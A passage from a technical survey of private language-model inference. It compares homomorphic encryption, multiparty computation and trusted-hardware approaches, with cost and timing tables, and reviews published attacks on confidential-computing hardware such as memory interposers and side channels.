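Most encrypted language models use CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. A CKKS client accepts the noise as a small inaccuracy instead of rounding it away, much as a neural network tolerates rounded weights. Bootstrapping in CKKS therefore restores the modulus and leaves the noise in place. In the toy scheme, the provider would reinterpret the pair that encrypts 1,519 modulo 10,000 as a pair modulo one million. The pair would then decrypt to 1,519 plus some unknown multiple of 10,000. The provider would remove that multiple with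 a polynomial that approximates taking the remainder. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping takes 15 successive multiplications and leaves room for 13 more.

A CKKS ciphertext typically holds 32,768 numbers, each in its own slot, and one operation acts on all of them. The provider can also rotate a ciphertext, which shifts every value by the same number of slots. To multiply a vector by a matrix, the provider multiplies rotated copies of the vector by the matrix's diagonals and adds the results. For example, the earlier matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the vector is (5, 7). Multiplying the main diagonal, (1, 4), by (5, 7) slot by slot gives (5, 28). Multiplying the other diagonal, (2, 3), by the rotated vector, (7, 5), gives (14, 15). The sum is (19, 43), the correct product.

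Rotations are slow. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured 0.07 milliseconds for an addition on an A100 chip, 0.36 for a multiplication by known numbers, 2.65 for a multiplication of two ciphertexts and 2.32 for a rotation. Designers therefore put much of their effort into arranging the numbers so that the provider needs few rotations.

Encryption also takes up a lot of memory. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that encrypting the vectors for 1,024 tokens expands them from about 2 megabytes to 1.3 gigabytes. Each client needs its own public keys for rotations and multiplications, which take up more than 20 gigabytes in the paper's example. Because two clients' data can't share a ciphertext, the provider loses much of the saving from batching.

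### Softmax and normalization as polynomials

CKKS can only add and multiply, so the provider has to replace exponentials, divisions and square roots with polynomials. Each polynomial is accurate only on the interval it was chosen for. The textbook approximation of exp(x), 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6, works well near zero, but at x = −6 it gives −23 instead of 0.002. Yu and colleagues found that two earlier systems, NEXUS and MOAI, computed softmax with expansions of this kind that can't handle the range of scores in Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. *ROSETTA* (2026) leaves both systems out of its speed comparison for the same reason.

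*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), presents Themis, a system that computes softmax more carefully. Programs normally subtract the highest score before taking exponentials, but the provider can't see which score is highest. Themis instead subtracts a fixed bound estimated from sample texts, then divides the scores by a power of two to fit them into a short interval. To undo the division, it repeatedly squares the softmax shares and divides each square by their sum. For example, scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give shares of 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186. One round of squaring and dividing turns these into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which are the shares for scores of 2, 1 and 0. Most layers need two rounds, and the last layer needs five.

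Each round of division requires another polynomial, which approximates 1/√x. So does normalization, which rescales each token's vector by its average size. A few entries in these vectors are far larger than the rest, so the polynomial would have to cover a wide interval and therefore have a high degree. Park and colleagues put some fixed tokens before the prompt to absorb the most extreme values. They also rotate the vectors' coordinates, which spreads each large entry across many coordinates.

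The loss of accuracy can be small. With polynomials but no encryption, the perplexity of Themis's version of Llama-3-8B rose from 12.67 to 12.79 on a short test of 1,016 tokens. Fan and colleagues also found that the activation function could tolerate an error of 0.02 instead of 0.0002, which cut the total degree of its polynomials from 2,048 to 736 and left the perplexity at 12.79. But their results table has only placeholders for the encrypted model's perplexity. Better evidence that the encrypted run works comes from three encrypted repetitions of one test, which all predicted the expected next token.

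An unusual prompt may still produce values outside the intervals. Themis adds a margin of 20 percent to the ranges it measured on sample texts. If a value falls outside even these wider ranges, the provider can't see it, and the client may decrypt a meaningless result.

### What the FHE timings cover

In September 2026 Themis processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 366.4 seconds on one H100. For comparison, Fan and colleagues adapted THOR, a system designed for BERT-base, a small model from 2018 that classifies text. Their THOR version took 1,651.9 seconds. It prepared each weight for a specific position in a specific ciphertext, which required 425,984 prepared pieces per layer. In the first layer, this preparation took 30.3 of the 41.4 seconds spent multiplying by weights. Themis arranges the data so that one prepared piece works for several ciphertexts, which cut the preparation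 to 1.1 seconds.

The 366.4 seconds cover only the provider's work on the model's 32 layers. They exclude the time spent on the client's encryption, choosing a token and running the model again for each new token.

Yu and colleagues added up separate measurements of the parts of Llama-3-8B and estimate that generating one token takes 97 seconds on an A100, so a 500-token reply would take more than 13 hours. Park and colleagues estimate 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 chips, based on the time for a single layer and excluding the step that picks the token. Only the last 128 of their prompt's 4,096 tokens are encrypted, so the client has to put everything confidential there.

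*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes its system as the first to run the whole generation loop under CKKS on a GPU server. With GPT-2 small, the system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds to generate each token. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take more than three days, even though GPT-2 small has less than a fiftieth as many weights as Llama-3-8B. Differences in software explain part of the gap between this measurement and estimates from separately timed parts, but the gap is still a reason to be cautious about such estimates.

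Picking the next token is a small part of the computation. *MOAI* (2026) reports finding the highest of 128,256 encrypted scores in 2.5 seconds. But the provider can't see when the model produces the token that ends a reply. Either the client must tell the provider to stop, which reveals the reply's length, or the provider must generate a fixed number of tokens every time.

### Several chips, and chips built for FHE

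*TurboFHE*, by You, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes software that automatically divides encrypted inference among several graphics chips. Using Park and colleagues' method, the software processed 128 private input tokens with Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. The decrypted vectors had a relative error of 0.035 percent. The run on eight chips was 3.7 times as fast but used more than twice as much total chip time.

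Dividing the work among chips is hard because they have to exchange large ciphertexts. When Gong and colleagues tested an older method with BERT-base, two chips took 2,531 seconds, while one chip took 1,617. Their system, AEGIS, keeps data that belongs together on the same chip and lets the chips compute while they exchange the rest.

| System | Model | What the timing covers | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
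| THOR, adapted | Llama-3-8B | reading 128 tokens | one H100 | 1,651.9 s |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | reading 128 tokens | one H100 | 366.4 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | reading 128 tokens | one H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | reading 128 tokens | eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | reading 4,096 tokens, 128 of them encrypted | eight RTX 4090s | 85 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | generating one token | eight RTX 4090s | 33 s |
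| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | generating one token | one A100 | 97 s |
| AEGIS | BERT-base | reading 128 tokens | four A100s | 192.8 s |
| AEGIS | BERT-base | reading 2,048 tokens | four A100s | 5,036.1 s |

An unprotected H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama-3-8B once, so TurboFHE is roughly 20,000 times slower. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20 CKKS-based systems and likewise put the gap at about four orders of magnitude. Only 20 percent of the implementations kept the entire prompt encrypted and ran a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts.

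At $3 per chip-hour, TurboFHE's single-chip run costs 7.9 cents, or about $615 per million prompt tokens. A laptop can run a model of this size for about 8 cents per million tokens, so nobody who can download the weights should pay for the encrypted version. For a proprietary model, the break-even table's user with patient records could pay up to about $3,250 per million tokens. If the model were as small as Llama-3-8B, that would be enough to read a record and give a yes-or-no answer. A written reply would be too expensive, because generating each token takes 97 seconds, which costs about $80,000 per million tokens.

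Chips built for FHE could narrow the gap. You and colleagues cite BTS and ARK, two designs for custom chips, and several accelerators built on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Cinnamon and Hydra spread the work over several specialized chips. All of these are research designs. Neither Cinnamon nor Hydra has a published implementation, so Gong and colleagues could compare AEGIS only with the way those two designs divide the work. None of the timings in the table comes from a chip built for FHE. A chip a hundred times as fast as an A100 would bring Cachemir's estimate down to about a second per token, which would be slow but usable.

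### Splitting a number into shares

Multiparty computation needs neither noise nor bootstrapping. To split a secret x between two servers, the client picks a random number r modulo a prime, then gives r to one server and x − r to the other. As with a one-time mask, neither number alone reveals anything about x.

To add two secrets, each server adds its own shares, without sending anything. To multiply, the servers need a precomputed triple, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. They work out α = x − a and β = y − b and reveal both to each other. This is safe because a and b are random and the servers use each triple only once. The product is then

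xy = c + αb + βa + αβ

Each server computes its part from its own shares of a, b and c, and only server 1 adds αβ. With x = 6 and y = 7 modulo 101, the numbers are:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 77 | 30 | 6 |
| y | 90 | 18 | 7 |
| x + y | 66 | 48 | 13 |
| a | 50 | 71 | 20 |
| b | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| c | 99 | 56 | 54 |
| α = x − a | 27 | 60 | 87 |
| β = y − b | 78 | 98 | 75 |
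| xy | 5 | 37 | 42 |

A third party can supply the triples, or the servers can produce them together with heavier cryptography. Either way, this work can happen before the client sends anything, and published timings often leave it out. *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server protocol with similar preparation, reports the time and size of its one-time keys separately from its online latency.

The servers must exchange messages for each multiplication. They can do many multiplications in one exchange, but a step that needs an earlier result has to wait for it. Softmax and comparisons involve long chains of such steps, so communication between the servers often limits the speed.

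### Protocols between a client and a provider

In a two-party protocol, the client can hold one of the shares. The client then doesn't have to trust two companies not to collude, and the provider can keep its weights secret from the client.

BOLT, BumbleBee and EncFormer combine homomorphic encryption with computation on secret shares. The provider multiplies the encrypted vectors by its weights under homomorphic encryption. Before a nonlinear step, it adds a random number r to the encrypted result m and sends the encrypted sum to the client, who decrypts it. The client's share is m + r and the provider's is −r. The two parties compute the nonlinear step on these shares, and each gets a share of the output. The client encrypts its new share, and the provider adds its own to get a ciphertext of the full output. Since this ciphertext is fresh, the provider never has to bootstrap.

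Zhu and colleagues compare EncFormer with earlier systems, including BLB, another protocol of this kind:

| System | GPT-2, 64 tokens, fast local network | BERT-base, 128 tokens, fast local network | BERT-base, slow connection | Data sent for BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 7.6 min | 15.5 min | 122.7 min | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | 2.9 min | 4.3 min | 21.3 min | 5.8 GB |
| BLB | 2.0 min | 2.5 min | 13.2 min | 3.0 GB |
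| EncFormer | 1.6 min | 2.1 min | 8.9 min | 2.2 GB |

The slow connection carries 100 megabits per second and has a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds. The figures for the earlier systems come from their own papers, so the hardware differs. The data column leaves out the ciphertexts exchanged when the parties switch between the two techniques, which add about 10 percent for EncFormer.

EncFormer's network times are calculated from the measured computing time, the amount of data and the number of exchanges. Zhu and colleagues ran the local computation for the nonlinear steps on an A100, so a client with a laptop would probably wait longer. BERT-base takes 4.5 milliseconds unprotected on the same chip, so the overhead is about 30,000-fold, no better than FHE's. At one cent per gigabyte, the price assumed earlier for Maverick, just sending the data would cost about $170 per million tokens,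 for a model with only about 110 million weights.

EncFormer also simplifies the nonlinear functions and retrains the model to use the simpler versions. Accuracy fell from 72.6 to 70.0 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and by a percentage point or less on two other tests. Nearly all of the loss came from the simplified functions and the retraining, not from the encryption.

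Long texts take especially long to process because attention compares every pair of tokens. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transformer with Mamba-2, a type of model whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A 12-layer Mamba-2 model processed a 2,048-token document in 77 minutes on one A100. AEGIS took 84 minutes on four A100s to process the same number of tokens with BERT-base, a transformer with the same number of layers.

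### Protocols with several servers

If the client splits its prompt among several servers, it can go offline while they work. Servers in the same data center can also exchange data much faster than a provider and a client at home. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA, which uses three servers, was the first MPC system to run a model with 7 billion weights and took about 5 minutes per token. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 seconds for PUMA and 832 for BumbleBee with the 7-billion-weight Llama model. *From Models to Services* notes that most tests of private inference still stop at models the size of BERT.

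But if all the servers that hold shares combine them, they can read everything, and in some designs a smaller group is enough. The client therefore needs to know who runs the servers. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests protocols for 11 to 63 parties on 11 machines from Alibaba Cloud. That is fine for measuring speed, but if a real service ran on these machines, one company could collect every share.

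Two separate companies are better, but both may rent machines from the same cloud operator or be subject to the same court, which could order them to hand over their shares. Separate contracts don't guarantee separate machines either, as the resellers that forwarded requests to MiniMax showed. Placing the servers in different countries makes it harder for any one government to obtain all the shares, but messages between them take longer to arrive. In EncFormer, which runs between a client and a provider, lengthening the round trip from 4 to 80 milliseconds raised the time for BERT-base from 4.6 to 8.9 minutes.

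Collusion also leaves no trace in the answer, because the servers can follow the protocol and compare their shares afterward. If they keep the shares, they can do this years later, perhaps after one server's operator has bought the other. Adding servers means more of them have to collude, but it slows the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the running time for small models from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays.

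The premise is most believable when the operators have opposing interests and the client helps choose them. For example, a group of hospitals could run one server and the model's owner could run the other. If the model's owner picks and pays every operator, the client is mostly trusting the owner.

### Hidden inputs and wrong answers

Themis, Cachemir, AEGIS, EncFormer and PUMA all assume an honest-but-curious provider. If the provider deviates from the protocol, encryption doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In the toy scheme, a provider that adds 100 to b turns an encrypted 3 into a 4 without knowing either number. Verifiable FHE is meant to prevent this by adding a proof that the provider ran the right computation.

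MPC has the same weakness. If server 1 reports 6 instead of 5 as its share of the product, the client gets 43 instead of 42 and cannot tell. A standard remedy is to choose a random number k that no server knows and give the servers shares of k·x as well as x for every secret x. To avoid detection, a server that adds 1 to its share of x must also add k to its share of k·x, so it has to guess k. With a large prime, it has almost no chance of guessing correctly. The drawback is that the servers have to store and process the extra shares.

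A deviating provider can also recover the key if the client reveals too much. If the client in the toy scheme publishes the exact value 302 instead of the rounded 3, the provider knows that b + a·s = 302, with no unknown error left. A few such equations are enough to find s. CKKS doesn't round the noise away, so its ordinary results have the same flaw. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio used it to recover secret keys. Clients can prevent the attack by adding fresh noise before they share a decrypted number. Sharing only the text of a chatbot's reply is much safer, because the text doesn't contain the exact scores behind it.

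## How trusted hardware isolates and attests a computation

Encrypted inference is slow because the provider's chips never work on readable data. A trusted execution environment (TEE), like the one that acted as Slalom's client, decrypts the prompt and runs the ordinary model at close to full speed. The hardware is meant to prevent the machine's owner from reading or changing anything inside. The client therefore trusts the chip's design and its manufacturer instead of relying on a hard mathematical problem. The industry calls this approach confidential computing.

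### One private request

Suppose the person with the blood test uses a provider whose model runs in a TEE. A private request then takes six steps:

1. Before any request arrives, the provider packs its server software into one file, called an image, and publishes the hash that the hardware should compute for it.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. It keeps the result in a register that software can extend but not overwrite: the new value is the hash of the old value together with the hash of the next piece. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order.
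3. The program inside the TEE generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The person's app sends a fresh random number, or nonce. The hardware returns an attestation, a signed document that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the program's public key.
5. The app verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the published one. It also looks for its own nonce, because the provider could otherwise send an old attestation.
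6. The app encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The program decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

The attestation has to identify the public key that the TEE uses for its encrypted connection with the app. Otherwise a provider could pass on a genuine attestation from some TEE while the app's connection ended at an ordinary server. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) puts the key's hash in the attestation's nonce field. In this system, a language model in a TEE reads someone's bank or health records and issues a certificate about them.

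jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe how a journal app from the small company sol pbc runs these checks on the user's own device. The app verifies AMD's signature for the processor, NVIDIA's for the graphics chip, and a fresh signed record of what the machine booted. The expected values are part of the app's open-source release, so the company can't change them without shipping a visible new release to everyone. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

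*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines three properties that the hardware needs. Execution integrity means that a provider can't get the client to accept an output that the loaded program did not produce. Memory confidentiality, defined by a version of the input-privacy game, means that a provider who sees everything outside the TEE can't tell which of two inputs is inside. Attestation unforgeability means that nobody can produce a valid attestation for something no TEE ran.

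Together, isolation and attestation give the client both correctness and privacy. They can also rule out a substituted model. If the image contains the hash of the 16-bit weights and the program checks the weights against it when loading them, the provider can't secretly run the 4-bit version. The machine's owner still sees the length of the prompt and reply, and when each token comes back.

### Memory encryption and the manufacturer's key

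The processor encrypts data when writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that stays inside the processor. Someone who taps the memory chips or controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, therefore gets only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) adds that a TEE must also switch off debugging features such as breakpoints, which would let an operator watch the program run.

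The client can trust the signature on an attestation because of a chain of keys. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. That certificate leads back to the manufacturer's root key, whose public half the client already has. A provider who imitates a TEE in software has no such certificate. sol pbc's app also refuses to use a machine if the chip's certificate shows a firmware version that is too old. The whole chain depends on the signing key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it from the chip could sign attestations for software that never ran.

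Many clients leave part of this checking to someone else. Cohere, an AI company, uses a service called Intel Trust Authority to check the evidence, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Breckenridge and colleagues ran their prototype on Google's cloud, which provides a token signed by Google instead of Intel's raw attestation. Their users therefore have to trust Intel and also trust Google to have checked Intel's signature.

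The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Xie and colleagues point out that it includes the client's checking program, as well as the hardware and the code in the TEE. A smaller base is easier to inspect. Their system only relays requests to model providers, and the code that handles readable prompts is 851 lines long. A TEE that runs a language model needs an operating system, drivers and an inference program, all of which are far larger.

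### From single programs to whole machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect a single process, called an enclave. The operating system is outside the enclave and can't read its memory, which keeps the trusted computing base small. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that early TEEs of this type had little memory and needed specially written software. Slalom had to work within 128 megabytes, while a language model needs many gigabytes.

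AMD's SEV-SNP (2021) and Intel's TDX (2023) protect an entire virtual machine instead. Developers can run their usual software in it, with as much memory as the server can provide. But the trusted computing base is larger because the operating system is inside the TEE. A flaw in the operating system can expose the prompt even though the hypervisor still has no access to it.

These technologies protect only the processor and its memory, but language models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which are separate devices. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with the H100 in 2022, and Google Cloud later offered virtual machines that combine processor and GPU protection. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, encrypts it again with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts it in a buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU copies the encrypted prompt and decrypts it into its own memory. The GPU also produces its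 own attestation and turns off its performance counters, which could reveal information about the computation.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two alternatives. In the first, the GPU holds the only key, so the processor passes along data it can't read and doesn't need a TEE. In the second, the provider can attach a chip that has no confidential mode to the processor's TEE as an extension, but something else then has to protect the chip and its connection.

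### Why the overhead is small

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) tested a prototype on an H100 in confidential mode. With the model Qwen-32B and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the TEE added just under 1 percent to the response time, which is low enough even for the heavy user in the break-even table.

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs as usual. Breckenridge and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to transfers between the processor and the GPU, because the sender has to encrypt the data and the receiver has to decrypt it. In text generation, these transfers are tiny. An 8,000-token prompt is about 32 kilobytes as a list of token numbers, and each new token adds four bytes.

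The fixed delay per transfer therefore matters more than the amount of data. Suppose encryption adds 0.1 milliseconds per token. For each token, an H100 needs about 19 milliseconds to read the 64 gigabytes of a 16-bit model with 32 billion weights, so encryption adds 0.5 percent to that time. With 1 billion weights, reading takes 0.6 milliseconds, and the same delay adds 17 percent.

Encryption delays large transfers more. If it limits the connection to 4 gigabytes per second instead of 50, loading the 64 gigabytes of weights takes 16 seconds instead of 1.3. The provider loads the weights only when it starts the model, but some providers also move a conversation's stored keys and values to ordinary memory between messages. For 8,000 tokens, a model like Qwen2.5-32B stores about 2 gigabytes of them, so bringing them back would take 0.5 seconds instead of 0.04.

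Hazy Research's figure doesn't establish the overhead for the largest models, which run on several GPUs that exchange data at every layer. The connections between the GPUs also need protection, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave them out of their design's scope. Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing, advertises support for several GPUs.

### Known code and good code

An attestation identifies the code in a TEE but doesn't show that the code is trustworthy. A server program that sent a copy of every prompt to the provider's staff would still get a valid attestation. The client has to know what the measured program does, so someone has to match the measurement to source code and read that code.

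Compiling the published source code often gives a different measurement from the one in the attestation, because compilers insert details such as dates and file paths. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the source code and get the same measurement.

A provider could still publish harmless code and run another version for one targeted customer. Transparency logs make this hard to hide. A log is a public list, stored in a hash tree so that the provider can add entries but can't remove any unnoticed. The client accepts only measurements in the log, so the provider would have to list the special version publicly. This doesn't prevent the provider from releasing harmful code, but it leaves evidence of the release.

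Outside auditors then have to examine the releases. Xie and colleagues propose that users, or their coding agents, audit the source code themselves, rebuild it and accept only the resulting measurement. In a small test, the researchers planted ten violations of the system's security rules; one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. That is encouraging for an 851-line relay, but an inference server is much harder to audit.

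Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that the software behind several specialist providers has had only one professional audit, zkSecurity's 2025 examination of dstack, on which Phala and NEAR AI build their services. Miller knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers this software. Volunteers do most of the auditing by collecting attestations and looking for anything the machine's owner could change without affecting the measurement, such as a setting that the software reads after it starts. They have found serious flaws this way, but they have also missed some.

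### What outsiders can check

Some services let users verify the code before they send a prompt, while others ask them to trust the company's own check.

| Service or design | Who checks the measurement | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | the user's device, against a public log | all production images and some source code |
| Google's Private AI Compute | — | neither source code nor images, as of June 2026 |
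| Cohere's Model Vault | Intel's service, and customers who check the reports | source code planned |
| Phala | the customer's software, against hashes the customer chooses | source code |
| Anthropic's design | a key server | a general description |

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts a request only for machines whose measurements appear in the public log. The machines have no remote shell for staff to log in through and no general-purpose logging. They use new random keys for their storage after every restart, so earlier data becomes unreadable.

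Apple also tries to prevent attackers from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, and the system that assigns requests to machines has no information about who sent them. An attacker who had broken into a few machines therefore couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to those machines.

Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the data centers, so users depend heavily on one company. Before a machine goes into service, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, and an outside observer monitors part of the process. Apple (2025) also issued a SOC 3 report, a standard public report on a company's controls, about the system that prepares the machines. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of listing it in the log, so a flawed release could still process requests for weeks before outsiders can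 examine it.

In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that components an attacker could use to steal data need attestations that rest on at least two independent manufacturers, so a single stolen signing key would not be enough to impersonate a machine. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet and promises to publish all the software images. It introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview.

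Google's own service, Private AI Compute, is harder to check. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system modeled on Apple's, the service is closed source and Google provides no compiled program to inspect. Users of more open services must still trust other parties. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists the chip manufacturers, the companies that run the relays, and the systems that monitor for abuse.

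In September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the addition costs customers nothing extra. Cohere registers the approved measurements with Intel and plans to release the full serving software as open source. Until it does, customers can confirm that a machine runs the software Cohere approved, but can't read that software.

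A Cohere director told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only when the machine starts. A report that arrives with the answer comes too late to protect the prompt, and Xie and colleagues criticize earlier attested gateways for this reason.

The specialist providers mostly serve open models with open-source software, so outsiders can in principle check nearly everything. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a client program that requests an attestation with a fresh nonce and verifies it on the customer's computer. The program compares the measurement with approved versions only if the customer has supplied the hashes of those versions. Without them, the customer learns that the machine is a genuine TEE, but not whether it runs the right code.

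*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a design that also aims to protect the model's weights. A small program, the loader, runs in its own virtual machine and passes data to the AI chips. Most of the inference software runs outside that machine and handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it often without putting prompts or weights at risk. The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed them. A key server releases the decryption keys after checking the loader's attestation.

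In this design, the key server determines what is trusted, and the customer doesn't check the attestation. Anthropic is considering independent key servers run by other parties. Because not all AI chips support confidential computing, Anthropic relies on its computing suppliers to secure the hypervisor and the data center, whereas a full TEE would not require trust in either. Anthropic called the work early research. In September 2026 it announced a different measure, which keeps stored data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

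OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware, and that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has set no date. 凤凰网 notes that the product is still in alpha and has no price. OpenAI offers it alongside the system that looks for misuse without showing prompts to staff. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali argues that attestation can also support such safety checks by giving customers technical guarantees about how the provider accesses and processes their data.

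## Where trusted hardware has failed

A client who accepts an attestation assumes that the chip isolates the TEE, that nobody has tampered with the machine, that the approved code is safe and runs inside the TEE, and that the manufacturer certifies only genuine chips. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that the first two assumptions can fail. In November 2026 two providers reported intrusions that succeeded because the approved code was unsafe or ran outside the TEE. Outsiders have almost no way to test whether the manufacturer certifies only genuine chips.

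### Chips that leak

A program in a TEE shares parts of the processor, such as its caches, with other software on the machine. A side channel is any effect of the program's work that other software can measure. If a program runs 1,200 instructions for a positive blood test and 1,000 for a negative one, anyone who can count the instructions learns the result without decrypting anything. Breckenridge and colleagues cite recent attacks that used instruction counts, performance counters and patterns in encrypted memory.

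A language model runs almost the same instructions for every prompt, but it looks up each token's vector in a large table. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, or two of the 4-kilobyte pages in which a hypervisor usually manages memory. If the CPU does the lookup, a hypervisor that can see which pages the program accesses can work out the tokens. Providers usually do the lookup on the GPU, whose internal memory the hypervisor doesn't manage.

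Design errors can expose data more directly. In 2022 Pietro Borrello and colleagues described ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in several recent Intel processors. When software read certain reserved addresses, the processor returned leftover data from an internal buffer, including data from SGX enclaves. The attacker needed administrator rights, which the machine's owner always has, but no special equipment. The researchers recovered encryption keys from enclaves, including a key that attestation depends on. Intel fixed the flaw by updating the microcode, the built-in instructions that control the processor.

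*SKYFALL* describes a flaw in how AMD processors predict where in the cache to find data. The processors use a short hash of the data's address, and different addresses can have the same hash. Software that controls the machine can exploit these collisions to recover data from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. AMD had already released patches for related flaws, but the patches left gaps that the new attack uses.

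*Mior* (2026) also breaks SEV-SNP with software alone, and does so more thoroughly than Skyfall. When an AMD server starts, a small security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attack misdirects this processor's reads and writes, so the setup appears to succeed but leaves the real table uninitialized. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge a valid attestation. Skyfall only exposes data, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

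A patch protects clients only if they refuse machines that lack it, as sol pbc's journal app does. Breckenridge and colleagues also require verifiers to reject machines where the provider has enabled a feature with known risks, such as live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. Patching can't protect prompts that an attacker has already read.

### Tampering with the memory bus

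In a doctoral thesis on the security of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, Wilke (2025) describes memory encryption as their defense against physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers publicized three attacks that get around this encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. A fourth attack followed in September 2026.

The attacks exploit two shortcuts that let server processors encrypt large memories quickly. One is deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This does not meet the definition of input privacy, which requires randomness.

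The other is that the encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't detect when the data it reads back is older than the latest version it wrote. A hash tree over the whole memory, with its root kept inside the chip, would allow it to detect old data. But for a terabyte of memory in 64-byte blocks, a tree that combines hashes in pairs has 34 levels, and checking them would slow the machine. Early SGX chips did check freshness, but they protected only 128 megabytes, for which such a tree has 21 levels.

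| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | $50 | read SGX data and defeated SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | about $1,000 | extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | under $1,000 | extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | read and changed TDX memory and forged a TDX attestation |

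WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks that record encrypted memory traffic and exploit its repetitions. Earlier research had put the cost of the recording equipment at around $170,000, but TEE.fail used equipment built from second-hand parts. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the key WireTap exposes lets an attacker forge attestations for any enclave on that machine. TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it also works against AMD's SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding, which is meant to keep the host from seeing encrypted memory.

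Battering RAM is an active attack. According to The Hacker News (2025), the interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then replay old encrypted data, and the processor accepts it.

DDR5 blocks that kind of redirection. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) get around this by making the memory discard selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers read another virtual machine's memory. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, so that a backdoored machine would pass attestation. An optional, stricter mode of TDX prevents the first attack but not the second. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel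 TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

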